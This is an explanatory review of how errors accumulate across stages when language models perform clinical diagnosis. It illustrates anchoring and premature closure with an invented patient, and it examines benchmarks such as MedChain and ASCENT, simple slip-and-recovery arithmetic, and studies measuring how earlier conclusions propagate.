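# Error accumulation in multi-step clinical reasoning by language models, and whether verification and backtracking reduce it

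## How a diagnosis is built in stages, and how language models are set to do it

A large language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text in reply to text. Researchers increasingly use these models for clinical reasoning, which means working from a patient's complaint, through questions and tests, to a diagnosis and a treatment. Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI in medicine*, found 557 studies of medical systems that carry out tasks in several steps. Most of the evidence in these studies comes from benchmarks, simulations and old records rather than from live care.

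Each step in a diagnosis starts from the conclusions of earlier steps. When one system performs every step, it relies on its own conclusions, so an early mistake can distort every later step, which is called error accumulation. The usual remedies are verification and backtracking, both of which clinicians used long before language models existed. Verification means checking a step before anything relies on it, and backtracking means returning to an earlier step and redoing whatever depended on it.

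### The diagnostic cycle

The National Academies' *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015) describes diagnosis as a loop. A clinician gathers information, interprets it together with what is already known, forms a working diagnosis, and judges whether the information is sufficient. If it isn't, the loop starts again. The information comes from the patient's history, physical examination, tests and other clinicians, in no fixed order.

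The working diagnosis usually begins as a differential diagnosis, the list of diseases still considered possible. The list shrinks as new findings make some diseases more likely and others less likely. Once only one or two remain, the clinician checks whether the leading candidate explains all the signs and symptoms, whether it fits the patient's physiology and risk factors, and whether a single disease is enough to explain the case. The National Academies committee considered this check most important before a risky test or treatment.

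A clinician may stop gathering information and start treatment before the diagnosis is certain, once the remaining doubt matters less than the harm of waiting. That point differs from disease to disease. The committee gives pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in an artery of the lung, as one example of a diagnosis that cannot wait, so a modest suspicion is enough to justify a test.

Mrs Brandt, an invented patient, is 61 and has been short of breath for three days. Her right side hurts when she breathes in. She has a cough, a temperature of 37.9 °C and a pulse of 108, and a chest X-ray shows a small shadow at the base of the right lung. The doctor diagnoses pneumonia, but the cause is a clot that formed in her left leg, broke loose and travelled to the lung. A surgeon replaced her left knee sixteen days ago, and her left calf is swollen. Both facts point to a clot, but nobody has asked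 about the operation or looked at the leg. The doctor's diagnosis would lead to antibiotics, but she needs an anticoagulant, a drug that stops clots from growing.

Two errors, anchoring and premature closure, could keep her doctor from reaching the right diagnosis. Anchoring is giving too much weight to one piece of information, often the earliest, and adjusting too little when more comes in. Premature closure is settling on a diagnosis before gathering the evidence needed to support it or rule out the alternatives. The two often occur together, since a doctor who is sure of pneumonia sees little reason to order the scan that would show the clot.

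*Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) found something like anchoring in almost exactly this situation. It covered 108,019 visits to US Veterans Affairs emergency departments by patients who had heart failure and were short of breath. Before the doctor arrived, a triage nurse recorded a reason for the visit, which mentioned heart failure about 4% of the time. Doctors tested for pulmonary embolism in 8.8% of visits when the note mentioned heart failure and 13.4% when it did not, after adjustment for age, risk factors and other differences. The tests counted were a D-dimer blood test, a contrast CT scan of the chest, a ventilation/perfusion scan and an ultrasound of the legs. When doctors did test, they did so about 15 minutes later if the note mentioned heart failure.

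Triage notes did not mention heart failure at random. Patients whose notes mentioned it had a longer history of the condition and fewer signs of clot risk, and some may have influenced the doctor themselves by attributing their symptoms to their heart. But 30 days later, about the same share of each group had a diagnosed embolism (1.2% and 1.1%). The mention of heart failure apparently did not help predict who had a clot, yet doctors tested for one a third less often when the note included it.

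Premature closure is easier to identify when we know what a suspected diagnosis requires the reasoner to consider. *VeriDx* (Cao and Chen, 2026) treats every disease that a model raises as a set of obligations. Anyone who proposes pulmonary embolism has to address imaging, the patient's level of risk, other causes of breathlessness, and what would rule embolism out. By that standard, Mrs Brandt's doctor settled on a diagnosis too early, and would have done so even if the answer had been pneumonia.

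### A complete case and a case that unfolds

Medical exam questions, long the standard test for language models, leave out most of this loop. An exam version of Mrs Brandt's case would give the knee operation, the swollen calf, the pulse and the X-ray in one paragraph, then ask for the most likely diagnosis. That question is not hard, because the writer has already done the difficult part of deciding which facts belong in the paragraph. Test results give away even more, because doctors order tests for conditions they suspect. If a case includes a CT scan of the lung arteries, somebody had already thought of a clot. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *ASCENT*, suggest that this may partly explain why models make fewer errors late in a case than early in it.

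Their own test splits 1,238 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam into 3,078 steps, which follow the order of a hospital chart: present illness, physical examination, laboratory results, imaging, and other results. At each step, the model receives the findings so far and the impressions from earlier steps, and must give its own impression of which disease or organ system it suspects. Physicians wrote the reference answers for just over half of the questions. A language model drafted the rest, and a physician and a medical student corrected the drafts.

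Cao and Chen use a coarser division. They reveal each of 188 real lung cases in three stages (the presentation, then examination results, then confirmatory evidence), and the models they tested did worse this way than when given the whole case at once.

In both designs the researchers decide what comes next, so Mrs Brandt's scan arrives on schedule even if the model is wrong about her case. *MedChain* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) removes part of this protection by making the model ask for information. The model starts with little more than the chief complaint. A second language model plays the patient and reveals examination findings only when asked directly, so a doctor model that doesn't ask about the legs won't learn about the calf.

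### Three kinds of pipeline

Here, a pipeline is any arrangement that takes a case through its stages in order. The simplest kind, prompt chaining, gives one model a fixed series of prompts and pastes the output of each stage into the next prompt. In *Clinical Agents*, Ge, Hu and colleagues (2026) used a chain like this as the baseline for their own system, which adds backtracking. A chain takes little compute and is easy to inspect, but it has no step for returning to an earlier stage. If "pneumonia" enters the text early, every later prompt contains it.

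A single agent with tools has more freedom. An agent is a model running in a loop, in which it picks an action, receives the result and picks again. It can search medical guidelines, query a patient database, call an image-analysis program or run short pieces of code. In ReAct, a widely used general pattern, the model alternates written reasoning with such actions. Fan and colleagues describe medical examples including EHRAgent, which writes code to query health records, and AgentMD, which chooses from more than 2,000 clinical calculators. With one model in control, the sequence of decisions is fairly easy to follow. The weakness is that every decision depends on that model's judgement. A calculator for clot risk would help Mrs Brandt only if the agent called it, and an agent that has settled on pneumonia has no obvious reason to do so.

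Multi-agent systems assign roles to several instances of a language model, which exchange messages and produce one answer. MedAgents gives its instances the roles of different medical specialists. MDAgents sends simple cases to one instance and hard ones to a group. In the system Liu and colleagues built for their benchmark, three specialists discuss the case, another agent decides from their summary, and agents responsible for later stages can return the result with objections. Separate roles are meant to reveal disagreement. Fan and colleagues point out that this depends on whether the exchange adds evidence or repeats what the model has already produced. The design can also pass on errors in a way that a simple chain cannot. In Liu's system, the specialists come from the department chosen at the referral stage, so a wrong referral also affects who discusses the patient.

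Real systems often mix these types. An agent in a multi-agent team may have its own tools, and a tool-using agent may work through stages in a fixed order.

### MedChain as a worked example

MedChain puts all of this into five stages, and the output of each feeds the next.

| Stage | What the model works from | What it produces | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialty referral | Chief complaint | One of 19 departments, then one or more of 156 sub-departments | Accuracy for the department, IoU for the sub-departments |
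| Test ordering | Conversation with the simulated patient | A set of examinations and tests | IoU |
| Examination | Medical images from the case | A written imaging report | Share of the reference report's claims that it contains |
| Diagnosis | Complaint, history, results, department | A diagnosis in free text | Grade from 1 to 5 by a language model |
| Treatment | Complaint, history, results, diagnosis | A set of treatment types | IoU |

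Liu and colleagues call the second stage "history-taking", but they score it on the examinations the model chooses, so Ge and colleagues' name for it, "test ordering", is better.

The cases come from iiYi, a Chinese medical website that has more than 20,000. The researchers discarded incomplete cases and kept 12,163, with 7,338 images. Five senior physicians then reviewed a random sample of 6,000, answering six yes-or-no questions about each case, such as whether the diagnosis was correct and the treatment suitable. They passed 94.7%, and the researchers revised or dropped the rest. The physicians did not review the cases outside the sample, which make up about half the collection.

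Some errors evidently remain. The example case in the paper's appendix is a patient with regular periods, an intrauterine device and an ovarian tumour, but her age is given as eight, presumably because a digit is missing, and the reference department is paediatrics. One case is little evidence of how common such errors are, but a model that sensibly referred this woman to gynaecology would be marked wrong, and its supposed error would carry into the later stages.

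The simulated patient is another weakness. One senior physician rated it over ten conversations on agreement with the record, consistency of symptoms over time and plausibility of responses to treatment, and the average scores ranged from 3.7 to 4.0 out of 5.

The answer categories are also broad. Test ordering offers nine kinds of physical examination and ten kinds of test, and "CT" is a single entry whether the scan looks for pneumonia or a clot. Treatment has eleven types, and "medication" would cover a cough syrup as well as Mrs Brandt's anticoagulant. The images for the examination stage come from the case file, so a model that never ordered a scan may apparently still read it. MedChain therefore probably understates how much damage badly chosen tests can do.

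### What the scores measure

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. It suits questions with one correct answer, such as which department should see the patient.

MedChain scores sets of tests and treatments by intersection over union (IoU), which is the number of items that the model's set and the reference set share, divided by the number of different items in the two sets together. Suppose the reference for Mrs Brandt lists a chest examination, a limb examination, blood tests, an X-ray and a CT scan. One model, whose leading diagnosis is pneumonia, orders the chest examination, the blood tests and the X-ray. It matches three of the five items, so it scores 0.6. Another model orders the limb examination, the blood tests and the CT scan. It also scores 0.6, although only this second set is likely to reveal the clot. Ordering all nineteen items would score 5/19, or 0.26. Unnecessary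 items and missing items both lower the score, but every missing item counts equally, however serious the omission.

F1 does a similar job for lists of suspected diseases. It combines precision (P), the share of the model's items that are correct, with recall (R), the share of the reference items that the model found:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

If the reference impression is pneumonia, heart failure and pulmonary embolism, and the model gives only pneumonia and heart failure, precision is 1, recall is 2/3 and F1 is 0.8. The score is high even though the model missed pulmonary embolism, the most immediately dangerous of the three. Choi and colleagues report micro-averaged F1, which pools the items from all cases before the calculation, so cases with long lists count for more. Because one disease can have several names, they used GPT-4.1 to classify each item as matching the reference, too broad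 or too specific, or wrong.

For imaging reports, a language model splits the reference report into separate claims and checks how many of them appear in the new report. This measures recall but not precision, so an invented finding doesn't lower the score.

MedChain's scheme grades free-text diagnoses from 1, which has nothing in common with the truth, to 5, which is a full match. Its example of a grade 2 is asthma diagnosed as pneumonia. Ge and colleagues divide the grade by 5 to put it on the same scale as the other scores, so the lowest possible result is 0.2 rather than zero. Reading Mrs Brandt's embolism as pneumonia might well earn 0.4. An average of 0.6 means that the typical diagnosis was "partially accurate", not that 60% of the patients got the right one.

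The grading seems fairly dependable. Ge's team compared the grading model with two clinicians on 202 cases, using Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. Kappa was 0.77 between the model and one clinician, 0.82 between the model and the other, and 0.88 between the two clinicians.

A system's overall MedChain score is the unweighted average of six numbers, two of which come from the referral stage. Choosing the right department and sub-department therefore counts twice as much as getting the diagnosis right.

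## How an early mistake reaches later decisions

Suppose a language model works through Mrs Brandt's case in stages, as in MedChain, and uses each stage's result in the next. An early mistake can affect her treatment in several ways, and in most of them every later step still looks reasonable.

### From the calf to the prescription

An early mistake reaches later decisions most directly when the model misreads or omits a finding. Suppose a nurse measures a patient's left calf and finds it swollen, but the model's summary of the examination omits the measurement. No later stage examines the patient, so a diagnosis stage that reads only the summary cannot determine whether the calf was swollen. *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes medical agents as systems that never observe a patient's condition directly and have to estimate it from images,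 reports and tool outputs.

A wrong hypothesis can also keep the evidence against it from being collected, because it steers the choice of tests. Suppose a patient has a pulmonary embolism (a clot in the lung), but the model rates pneumonia three times as likely and orders a blood test for inflammation. If 90% of patients with pneumonia and 75% of comparable patients with an embolism would test positive (both figures are invented), a positive result raises the odds of pneumonia from 3 to 1 to 3.6 to 1. The model has read the result and updated correctly, but it is now more confident in the wrong diagnosis. A CT scan of the lung arteries, done instead of the blood test, could have reversed the odds. If the scan is thirty times as likely to show a clot with an embolism as with pneumonia, seeing one makes the odds 10 to 1 in favour of embolism. But a model trying to confirm pneumonia would not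 order that scan. Emergency doctors in the study by Ly and colleagues showed a similar pattern when a triage note mentioned heart failure.

Summaries can turn a guess into a stated fact. A model may first write "possible pneumonia", and two stages later the record contains only "pneumonia". Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, measured how often this happens. They used a rule-based program to extract 9,184 medical claims from 1,200 hospital documents, along with the words that mark how certain each claim is, such as "likely" or "cannot exclude". Three models then wrote either a handover summary for another clinician or a plain-language version for the patient. Without special instructions, the models kept the original level of certainty less than half the time and made about two in five claims definite. Explicitly telling them to preserve hedged statements did not fully prevent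 this. Two reviewers found 82% of a sample of the extracted claims correct, so some of the apparent losses of certainty may be labelling errors.

The wording matters because clinicians may order more imaging for a possible diagnosis but go straight to treatment for a definite one. *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation* (2026) likewise describes hedged wording as a guide to the next tests and to starting or withholding treatment. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term in its title for the loss of hedging, when the next component receives a polished answer without the doubt that should have prompted another check. Attaching a confidence score helps only a little, according to *LProp* (2026), because a score leaves out the alternatives. For example, "pneumonia, 70%" omits that a clot accounts for most of the other 30%.

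An unsupported diagnosis may do harm even when it is still worded as a possibility. Liu, Nguyen and Gurgenci (2026), in *AI in the Clinical Documentation Loop*, had a model plant an unconfirmed diagnosis, always in hedged wording, in a note from a real hospital record, and had other models summarise the hospital stay. With the main model, the planted diagnosis reappeared in 24.6% of summaries when it was one that often accompanies the patient's main disease, and in 16.1% when it was not. The wording was almost always still hedged. A clinician on the team reviewed 24 cases and judged 14 of the planted diagnoses unsupported. Seven of those 14 reached the summary, and the clinician thought five of the seven likely to cause needless tests or a change in care, though this sample is tiny.

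By now Mrs Brandt's record contains the word "pneumonia" in the first impression, the reason for the X-ray, the imaging report and a summary. All four mentions are based on one small shadow on the lung. A model that treats them as separate evidence counts the same observation four times. This mistake is easy to make in a simple chain, because the model's earlier conclusions and the patient's findings appear in the same prompt as the same kind of text.

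A model chooses treatment based on its diagnosis, so a wrong diagnosis can lead to the wrong treatment. Antibiotics are a sensible treatment for pneumonia, so if the model has wrongly diagnosed pneumonia, a check that only compares the drug with the diagnosis won't detect the error. If Mrs Brandt also takes paracetamol and her temperature falls, the model may record this in the next note as a response to the antibiotics, which would seem to support the wrong diagnosis.

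Once treatment starts, correcting the record no longer undoes the error. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) tested a non-medical version of this problem in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*. They paused agents that had just entered a wrong value in a planning grid, edited the history, and had another model continue. With a truthful note about the error, the second model got 66% of the remaining entries right, compared with 51% with an uninformative note of the same length. When they instead rewrote the history to show the correct value but left the wrong one in the grid, the model got 44% right, compared with 50% when the history was unedited. Truthfulness was not the only difference between the two edits, since the note also came from a user and left the original error visible. Still, replacing "pneumonia" with "embolism" in Mrs Brandt's notes without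 changing the antibiotic order could be worse than leaving the notes alone.

### Slips and recoveries

The usual arithmetic of error accumulation is simple. If each of n stages goes wrong with probability e, the stages are independent, and no stage can repair an earlier error, the whole chain is correct with probability

(1 − e)^n

With five stages and e = 0.1, the formula gives 0.9^5, or 59%. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) traces the formula's use for language models to a 2023 argument by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, who applied it to each piece of text a model produces.

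Real pipelines sometimes recover, so a more useful model has two rates. The slip rate e is the chance that a stage turns a correct line of reasoning into a wrong one. The recovery rate r is the chance that it turns a wrong line back into a correct one. If P(t) is the chance that the reasoning is correct after stage t, then

P(t+1) = P(t)(1 − e) + (1 − P(t))r

Starting from a correct reading of the case, with e = 0.1, the chance of still being right develops as follows.

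| After stage | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 81% | 83% | 86% |
| 3 | 73% | 78% | 84% |
| 4 | 66% | 75% | 84% |
| 5 | 59% | 72% | 84% |

The probability of being correct, P, stops falling when slips and recoveries balance, that is, when P × e equals (1 − P) × r, where e is the slip rate and r is the recovery rate. At that point P equals r/(e + r), which is 83% for e = 0.1 and r = 0.5. Without recovery, P falls toward zero as the chain gets longer. Reaching 84% after five stages without recovery would require cutting the slip rate from 10% to about 3.5%.

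A stage that inherits correct work is right with probability 1 − e, and one that inherits wrong work is right with probability r. The difference, 1 − e − r, measures how much a stage depends on the work it inherits. With e = 0.1, the difference is 0.9 without recovery (r = 0) and 0.4 with r = 0.5. If r were 0.9, the difference would be zero. Each stage would then be right 90% of the time whatever it inherited, and errors would not propagate.

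### Where patients break the model

The model assumes that all stages are equal, but clinical stages differ. Suppose one stage goes wrong 30% of the time and the other four 10%. With a recovery rate of r = 0.5, a five-stage chain ends up right 83% of the time if the weak stage comes first, but only 67% if it comes last. Early mistakes do less harm in this calculation because later stages can repair them. In Mrs Brandt's case, an early mistake is likely to do more harm than a late one because it also lowers the recovery rate. A language model that has ordered only pneumonia tests has little evidence it could use to correct its mistake.

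Decisive evidence makes recovery more likely. If the patient does get the scan, perhaps because a hospital rule requires one for breathless patients after surgery, the chance of recovering from the mistake at that stage, r, may be close to 1. A constant r averages over stages where recovery is nearly impossible and stages where it is nearly certain.

Errors are also correlated across stages, partly because some cases are harder than others. If half the patients are easy cases with a slip rate of 2% per stage and half are hard cases with a rate of 18%, the average is still 10%, but without recovery 64% of cases are right after five stages instead of 59%. Among cases that are still right, the slip rate falls from 10% at the first stage to about 7% at the fifth. This happens without any improvement in reasoning, because more of the hard cases have already gone wrong and those that remain are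 mostly easy.

Models repeat particular mistakes as well. In *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (2026), two small models answered the same mathematics problems many times without seeing their earlier attempts. About 46% of one model's wrong answers, and 47% of the other's, matched a wrong answer that the same model had already given to that problem. A second opinion from the same model is therefore far from independent, including when a system uses a model to review its own work.

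### Tests of the constant slip rate

General research on long tasks has tested these assumptions more directly than medical research has. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) used a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The model received a dictionary that gives each word a number, then one word per turn, and had to keep a running total of the words' numbers. Almost every model got the first turn right, but more than half the runs of Qwen3-32B, the best model in the main comparison, contained a mistake within 15 turns.

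To find the cause, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a set in which they controlled the share of errors. They scored only the new addition, so an earlier wrong total did not count against the model. The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning, and it also affected larger models. The slip rate in the arithmetic above therefore rises as errors build up. Asking models to recheck their totals did not fully fix the problem, but showing them only the most recent turns helped considerably.

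Qwen3 models that reason at length before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their reasoning did not refer back to those answers. That protection is less likely in a diagnostic pipeline, where each stage is supposed to use the earlier stages' answers.

Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) came closer to that situation in *Contextual Drag*. They gave reasoning models a wrong solution to the problem they had to solve and told them to check it first. Performance typically fell by 10 to 20%. On a set of hard competition problems, gpt-oss-20b dropped from 52% to 18%. Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not remove the effect, and in a number puzzle their new attempts still resembled the draft in structure. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lost much less, between zero and about six points on most of the mathematics sets, and newer models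 may be even less affected. But marking "pneumonia" as doubtful in the record may not stop it from influencing a weaker model's next answer.

### Does error compound exponentially?

On repetitive tasks, accuracy can fall faster than (1 − e)^n. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, had models replace letters in long strings and add large numbers. Accuracy held up at first, then collapsed around a characteristic length. Their fitted curve has one parameter for the basic error rate and another for how strongly errors build on each other. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, suggest that errors on such tasks may occur when small inaccuracies in a model's attention add up past a threshold. Their two-parameter formula matched the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek R1 on many but not all tasks.

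Even very long tasks can succeed, though. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports completing one by splitting it into the smallest possible steps and correcting errors along the way. But fewer steps in diagnosis have an answer that a program can check. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) say that agents struggle with long-range planning because early errors affect every later step and there is no immediate sign of whether a plan is good.

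Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that, for more varied work, an agent's risk of failure stays constant throughout a task. The agent would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds 50% of the time, and would succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long. Task length here is the time a human needs. In 2026 Ord changed his mind and concluded that the risk declines during a task.

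But Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that success rates plotted against task length cannot establish such a decline. As with the easy and hard patients, a mixture of tasks, each with constant or even rising risk, can produce exactly the same curve. Repeated runs of one task are more informative because they share its difficulty. Zhao reanalysed repeated runs collected by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, and found no evidence that risk declines within a task. For five leading models in the older of two datasets, the results suggested that risk rises on average. In the newer dataset, the answer depended on how METR had obtained its figures for how long each task takes people. The rising pattern may mean that errors compound, or only that the tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people.

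### How often later steps repair earlier ones

*When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found that agents operating desktop programs and websites corrected 54.8% of their desktop errors and 32.8% of their web errors without help, typically within two or three steps. These figures are shares of errors corrected by the end of a run, so they can't be used as values for r, which is a chance per stage. Correcting only some errors brought little benefit. Agents completed 60% of tasks when they had corrected every error, 18% when they had corrected only some, and 21% when they had corrected none. An agent that types in the wrong box can also see the result on the screen, but a wrong diagnosis produces no such signal, and paracetamol can lower the patient's fever and make the treatment look successful.

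Barrak (2025), in *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, tracked individual answers through a three-stage pipeline. A planner proposes an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor works on the question after seeing that answer, and a critic reviews the result and gives the final answer. Barrak tested eight combinations of GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 673 questions, and recorded when a stage corrected a wrong answer or made a right one wrong.

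Barrak gives repairs and spoiled answers as percentages of all questions, which makes both look rare. The paper describes these percentages as pooled over all experiments, but they exactly match the results on one set of 263 exam questions. Converting them to counts gives 377 wrong planner answers in the 2,104 runs on that set. Executors repaired 101 of those answers and spoiled 11 correct ones, then critics repaired 78 and spoiled 19. Executors and critics each repaired about 27% of the wrong answers they received and spoiled about 1% of the correct ones. Of the 228 answers that were wrong at the end, at least 198 had been wrong since the planner's step.

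So early errors dominated the final failures, as Barrak concludes, but errors did not accumulate. Accuracy rose from 82% after the planner to 86% after the executor and 89% after the critic. The design makes recovery easier because the planner already answers the whole question, and each later stage sees the same question and can work it out afresh, often with a different model. A stage that chooses Mrs Brandt's treatment cannot correct her diagnosis in this way if the scan that would have shown the error was never done.

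## What tests of staged diagnosis show about propagation

Researchers can measure how much earlier mistakes affect later stages by running the same cases twice. In own-output evaluation, also called rollout, each stage receives the model's own earlier conclusions. In expert-context evaluation, each stage receives correct conclusions written by clinicians. If the model does worse with its own conclusions, the difference appears to be the effect of propagation.

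That difference can mislead, because an expert's notes can reveal the answer as well as remove mistakes. Suppose a clinician writes "probable pulmonary embolism, order a CT of the lung arteries" in Mrs Brandt's record. A model that then diagnoses an embolism has mostly copied the answer, so its success is weak evidence of how it would have reasoned from a correct but less revealing starting point.

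### A collapse at the first step

The largest reported effect comes from ASCENT, a test that Choi and colleagues built from exam questions split into chart steps. The highest-scoring model they tested was o3-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI released in early 2025. Its F1 was 0.72 when given expert impressions and 0.10 when it used its own.

| Step | F1 with expert context | F1 with own outputs |
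|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.62 | 0.00 |
| All steps | 0.72 | 0.10 |

Choi and colleagues also report that o3-mini gave a wrong impression in 275 cases and recovered in none of them. They call error propagation a fundamental obstacle to clinical use.

In the first row, the score falls from 0.66 to 0.14, but propagation cannot explain this drop because no earlier step had produced an error. Each case opens with the chief complaint, and the benchmark defines no impression for it because a few words of symptoms are too little to base one on. Step 1 comes next, so there is no earlier impression to pass on in either evaluation, and the two prompts should be identical.

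Something else must have differed between the two runs. In rollout, the model may have written an impression for the chief complaint alone, contrary to the benchmark's definition, and then been misled by its guess based on "shortness of breath". Alternatively, the prompt format or the extraction of answers may have changed, so that acceptable answers counted as wrong. Choi and colleagues report the drop at step 1 but don't explain it.

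Whatever caused the gap at step 1 probably affected the later steps too, so only the growth in the gap after step 1 could be due to propagation. The gap grows from 0.52 at step 1 to 0.78 at step 3, and more than half of that growth comes from the rising score with expert context. Some of that rise may come from steps where the expert context already contains the reference answer, because the annotators kept the previous impression when new findings did not justify changing it.

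The count of zero recoveries is also too unreliable to justify setting r = 0 in the slip-and-recovery arithmetic. The 275 "cases" are 90.2% of a test set of 305 items, but those items are steps from about 124 patients (a tenth of the 1,238 questions). The 275 are therefore apparently wrong steps, and at least 90 or so of them must be the last step of a case, with no later step at which to recover. If the count treats every step as a separate case, as the total of 305 suggests, it could only have been zero.

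Another experiment in the same paper suggests the opposite. On a subset of 75 cases, the researchers kept the expert context but replaced the most recent impression with a wrong one. o3-mini scored 0.67 before the change, 0.65 when the planted impression was an unrelated diagnosis, 0.66 when it was too broad and 0.62 when it was too specific. It scored 0.68 when the researchers swapped the impressions of two consecutive steps. Scoring the main test with a different judge model changed F1 by 0.08, more than any of these alterations did.

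A model should recover more easily from planted mistakes than from its own. The researchers changed only the latest impression and left the earlier ones correct, and a model can dismiss an unrelated disease more easily than a plausible rival. For Mrs Brandt, a mistaken impression of "pneumonia" would do more harm than one of "kidney stones". Even so, a loss of at most 0.05 is hard to reconcile with a loss of 0.62.

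Choi and colleagues ran the same tests on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model they had trained on ASCENT. It scored 0.54 with expert context and 0.01 with its own outputs. Planting unrelated diagnoses did little harm (0.63), but planting impressions that were too broad lowered the score to 0.15. This may be because the model was trained on thousands of steps in which the earlier impression was always right, which teaches a model to rely on that impression, and one as broad as "respiratory disorder" gives it little information. The unexplained fault at step 1 may also have lowered its rollout score, but the planted impressions do not share that fault.

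A pipeline may pass on vague conclusions as well as false ones. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) describes a related pattern in cancer cases that unfold over several rounds. The models kept to the level of detail of their first diagnosis when later evidence called for a precise molecular subtype, although they did not cling to a wrong category of disease.

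### What the expert notes give away

Cao and Chen tested newer models on real patients, using the same 188 lung cases they used to test their verifier. The model writes a differential diagnosis and a test plan in each of the first two stages, then gives its final diagnosis in the third. They first let the model do all three stages itself, then substituted a specialist's work for the model's in the first stage, and then in the first two. The table gives the accuracy of the final diagnosis for five of the eleven models, with recall in brackets.

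| Model | Own work throughout | Expert first stage | Expert first and second stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.30 (0.64) | 0.36 (0.72) | 0.88 (0.90) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.29 (0.47) | 0.35 (0.55) | 0.79 (0.82) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.38 (0.54) | 0.44 (0.62) | 0.84 (0.86) |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.43 (0.55) | 0.49 (0.63) | 0.84 (0.86) |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.56 (0.62) | 0.61 (0.69) | 0.82 (0.84) |

Replacing the first stage with a specialist's notes raised final diagnostic accuracy by 5 to 7 points for every model, with or without images. Replacing the second stage as well added another 21 to 52 points, which suggests that first-stage mistakes were not the main cause of wrong final diagnoses. The first-stage gains are oddly uniform, since with 188 cases chance alone should spread them more widely, unless the specialist's notes correct the diagnosis for mostly the same patients each time.

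That substitution changes three things at once, so it doesn't establish that the models go wrong at the second stage. It removes the model's own wrong hypotheses. It also supplies a specialist's updated list of suspected diseases, which will usually include the right one. Cao and Chen delete the final diagnosis if it appears in the opening presentation, but they cannot delete it from a differential diagnosis, which has to name diseases. Finally, the substitution probably brings in better evidence, because the system releases results only for tests that the plan ordered, and later findings only if they bear on the current list and tests. For example, a specialist who suspects a clot orders Mrs Brandt's scan, and the model can then read it.

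The results suggest that the notes reveal much of the answer. When the models worked alone, their accuracy ranged from 0.20 to 0.56. With both stages supplied, it ranged from 0.71 to 0.89. The lowest scorer, a medical model called AntAngelMed, went from 0.20 to 0.71. Models of such different ability score this close together when the remaining task is easy, and it is fairly easy to pick the most likely disease from a specialist's short list with the confirming test result alongside. To separate the effect of these hints from the effect of removing earlier mistakes, one could supply the specialist's test results without the list, or the list without the right disease. Cao and Chen did neither, so their 58-point gain for GPT-5.5 is an upper limit on how much accuracy it lost to its earlier mistakes.

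Part of that gain apparently came from naming fewer wrong diseases. GPT-5.5 working alone had a recall of 0.64, so it named the right diagnosis far more often than its accuracy of 0.30 suggests. With full expert help, its recall rose by 26 points, less than half the rise in accuracy. The F1 of 0.39 it scored alone implies a precision of roughly 0.28, so about seven in ten of the final diagnoses it listed were wrong. Cao and Chen also remark that models expand their lists too much and then fail to narrow them.

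Long lists partly explain why small Qwen models from 2024 beat the leading models of 2026 in the table. Qwen2.5-14B had almost the same recall as GPT-5.5 (0.62) but listed fewer wrong diseases, with a precision of roughly 0.51. List length can't be the whole explanation, because the 14B model also had better recall than Qwen2.5-72B and much better recall than Claude Opus 4.6. When the smallest model in a family ranks first, there is reason to suspect the scoring or the prompts, and to be careful with the first column of the table, which is the baseline for all the gains.

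### A wrong belief when the evidence stays the same

Changing only the earlier conclusion gives a cleaner measure of its influence. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, did this with the records of 2,000 intensive-care patients, half of whom later went onto a ventilator. At up to four points in the first day, a model estimated each patient's chance of needing a ventilator within the next 24 hours.

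In the first comparison, the model saw either the patient's current measurements alone or the same measurements with its own previous assessment. Across 4,580 estimates, seeing the previous assessment increased the error in 46% and reduced it in 30%. The average error grew by 3.6 percentage points. The main model was Qwen3-8B, a small model. Seven others, none larger than 32 billion parameters, also got worse on average, though for some the error grew by less than one percentage point.

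In the second comparison, the researchers kept the measurements fixed and varied what they told the model its earlier estimate had been, from 10% to 90%. The new estimate was 26 percentage points higher when the model was told 90% than when it was told 10%. The difference was 24 points when they repeated the experiment with another outcome, the need for drugs that support blood pressure. Telling the model that the earlier assessment might be wrong or out of date reduced this effect by just over one point and made the estimates slightly less accurate.

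This is direct evidence of propagation. About a third of the difference carried over. If each later estimate kept the same share, an 80-point mistake would shrink to 26 points, then to 9, then to 3. Mistakes would fade in this setting because new measurements arrive every six hours regardless of the model's estimate. Overestimates of a patient's risk may fade more slowly than underestimates, because strong signs of deterioration raised the estimated risk by 45 points on average, while matching signs of improvement lowered it by only 26. Limited room at the bottom of the scale explains only part of this difference.

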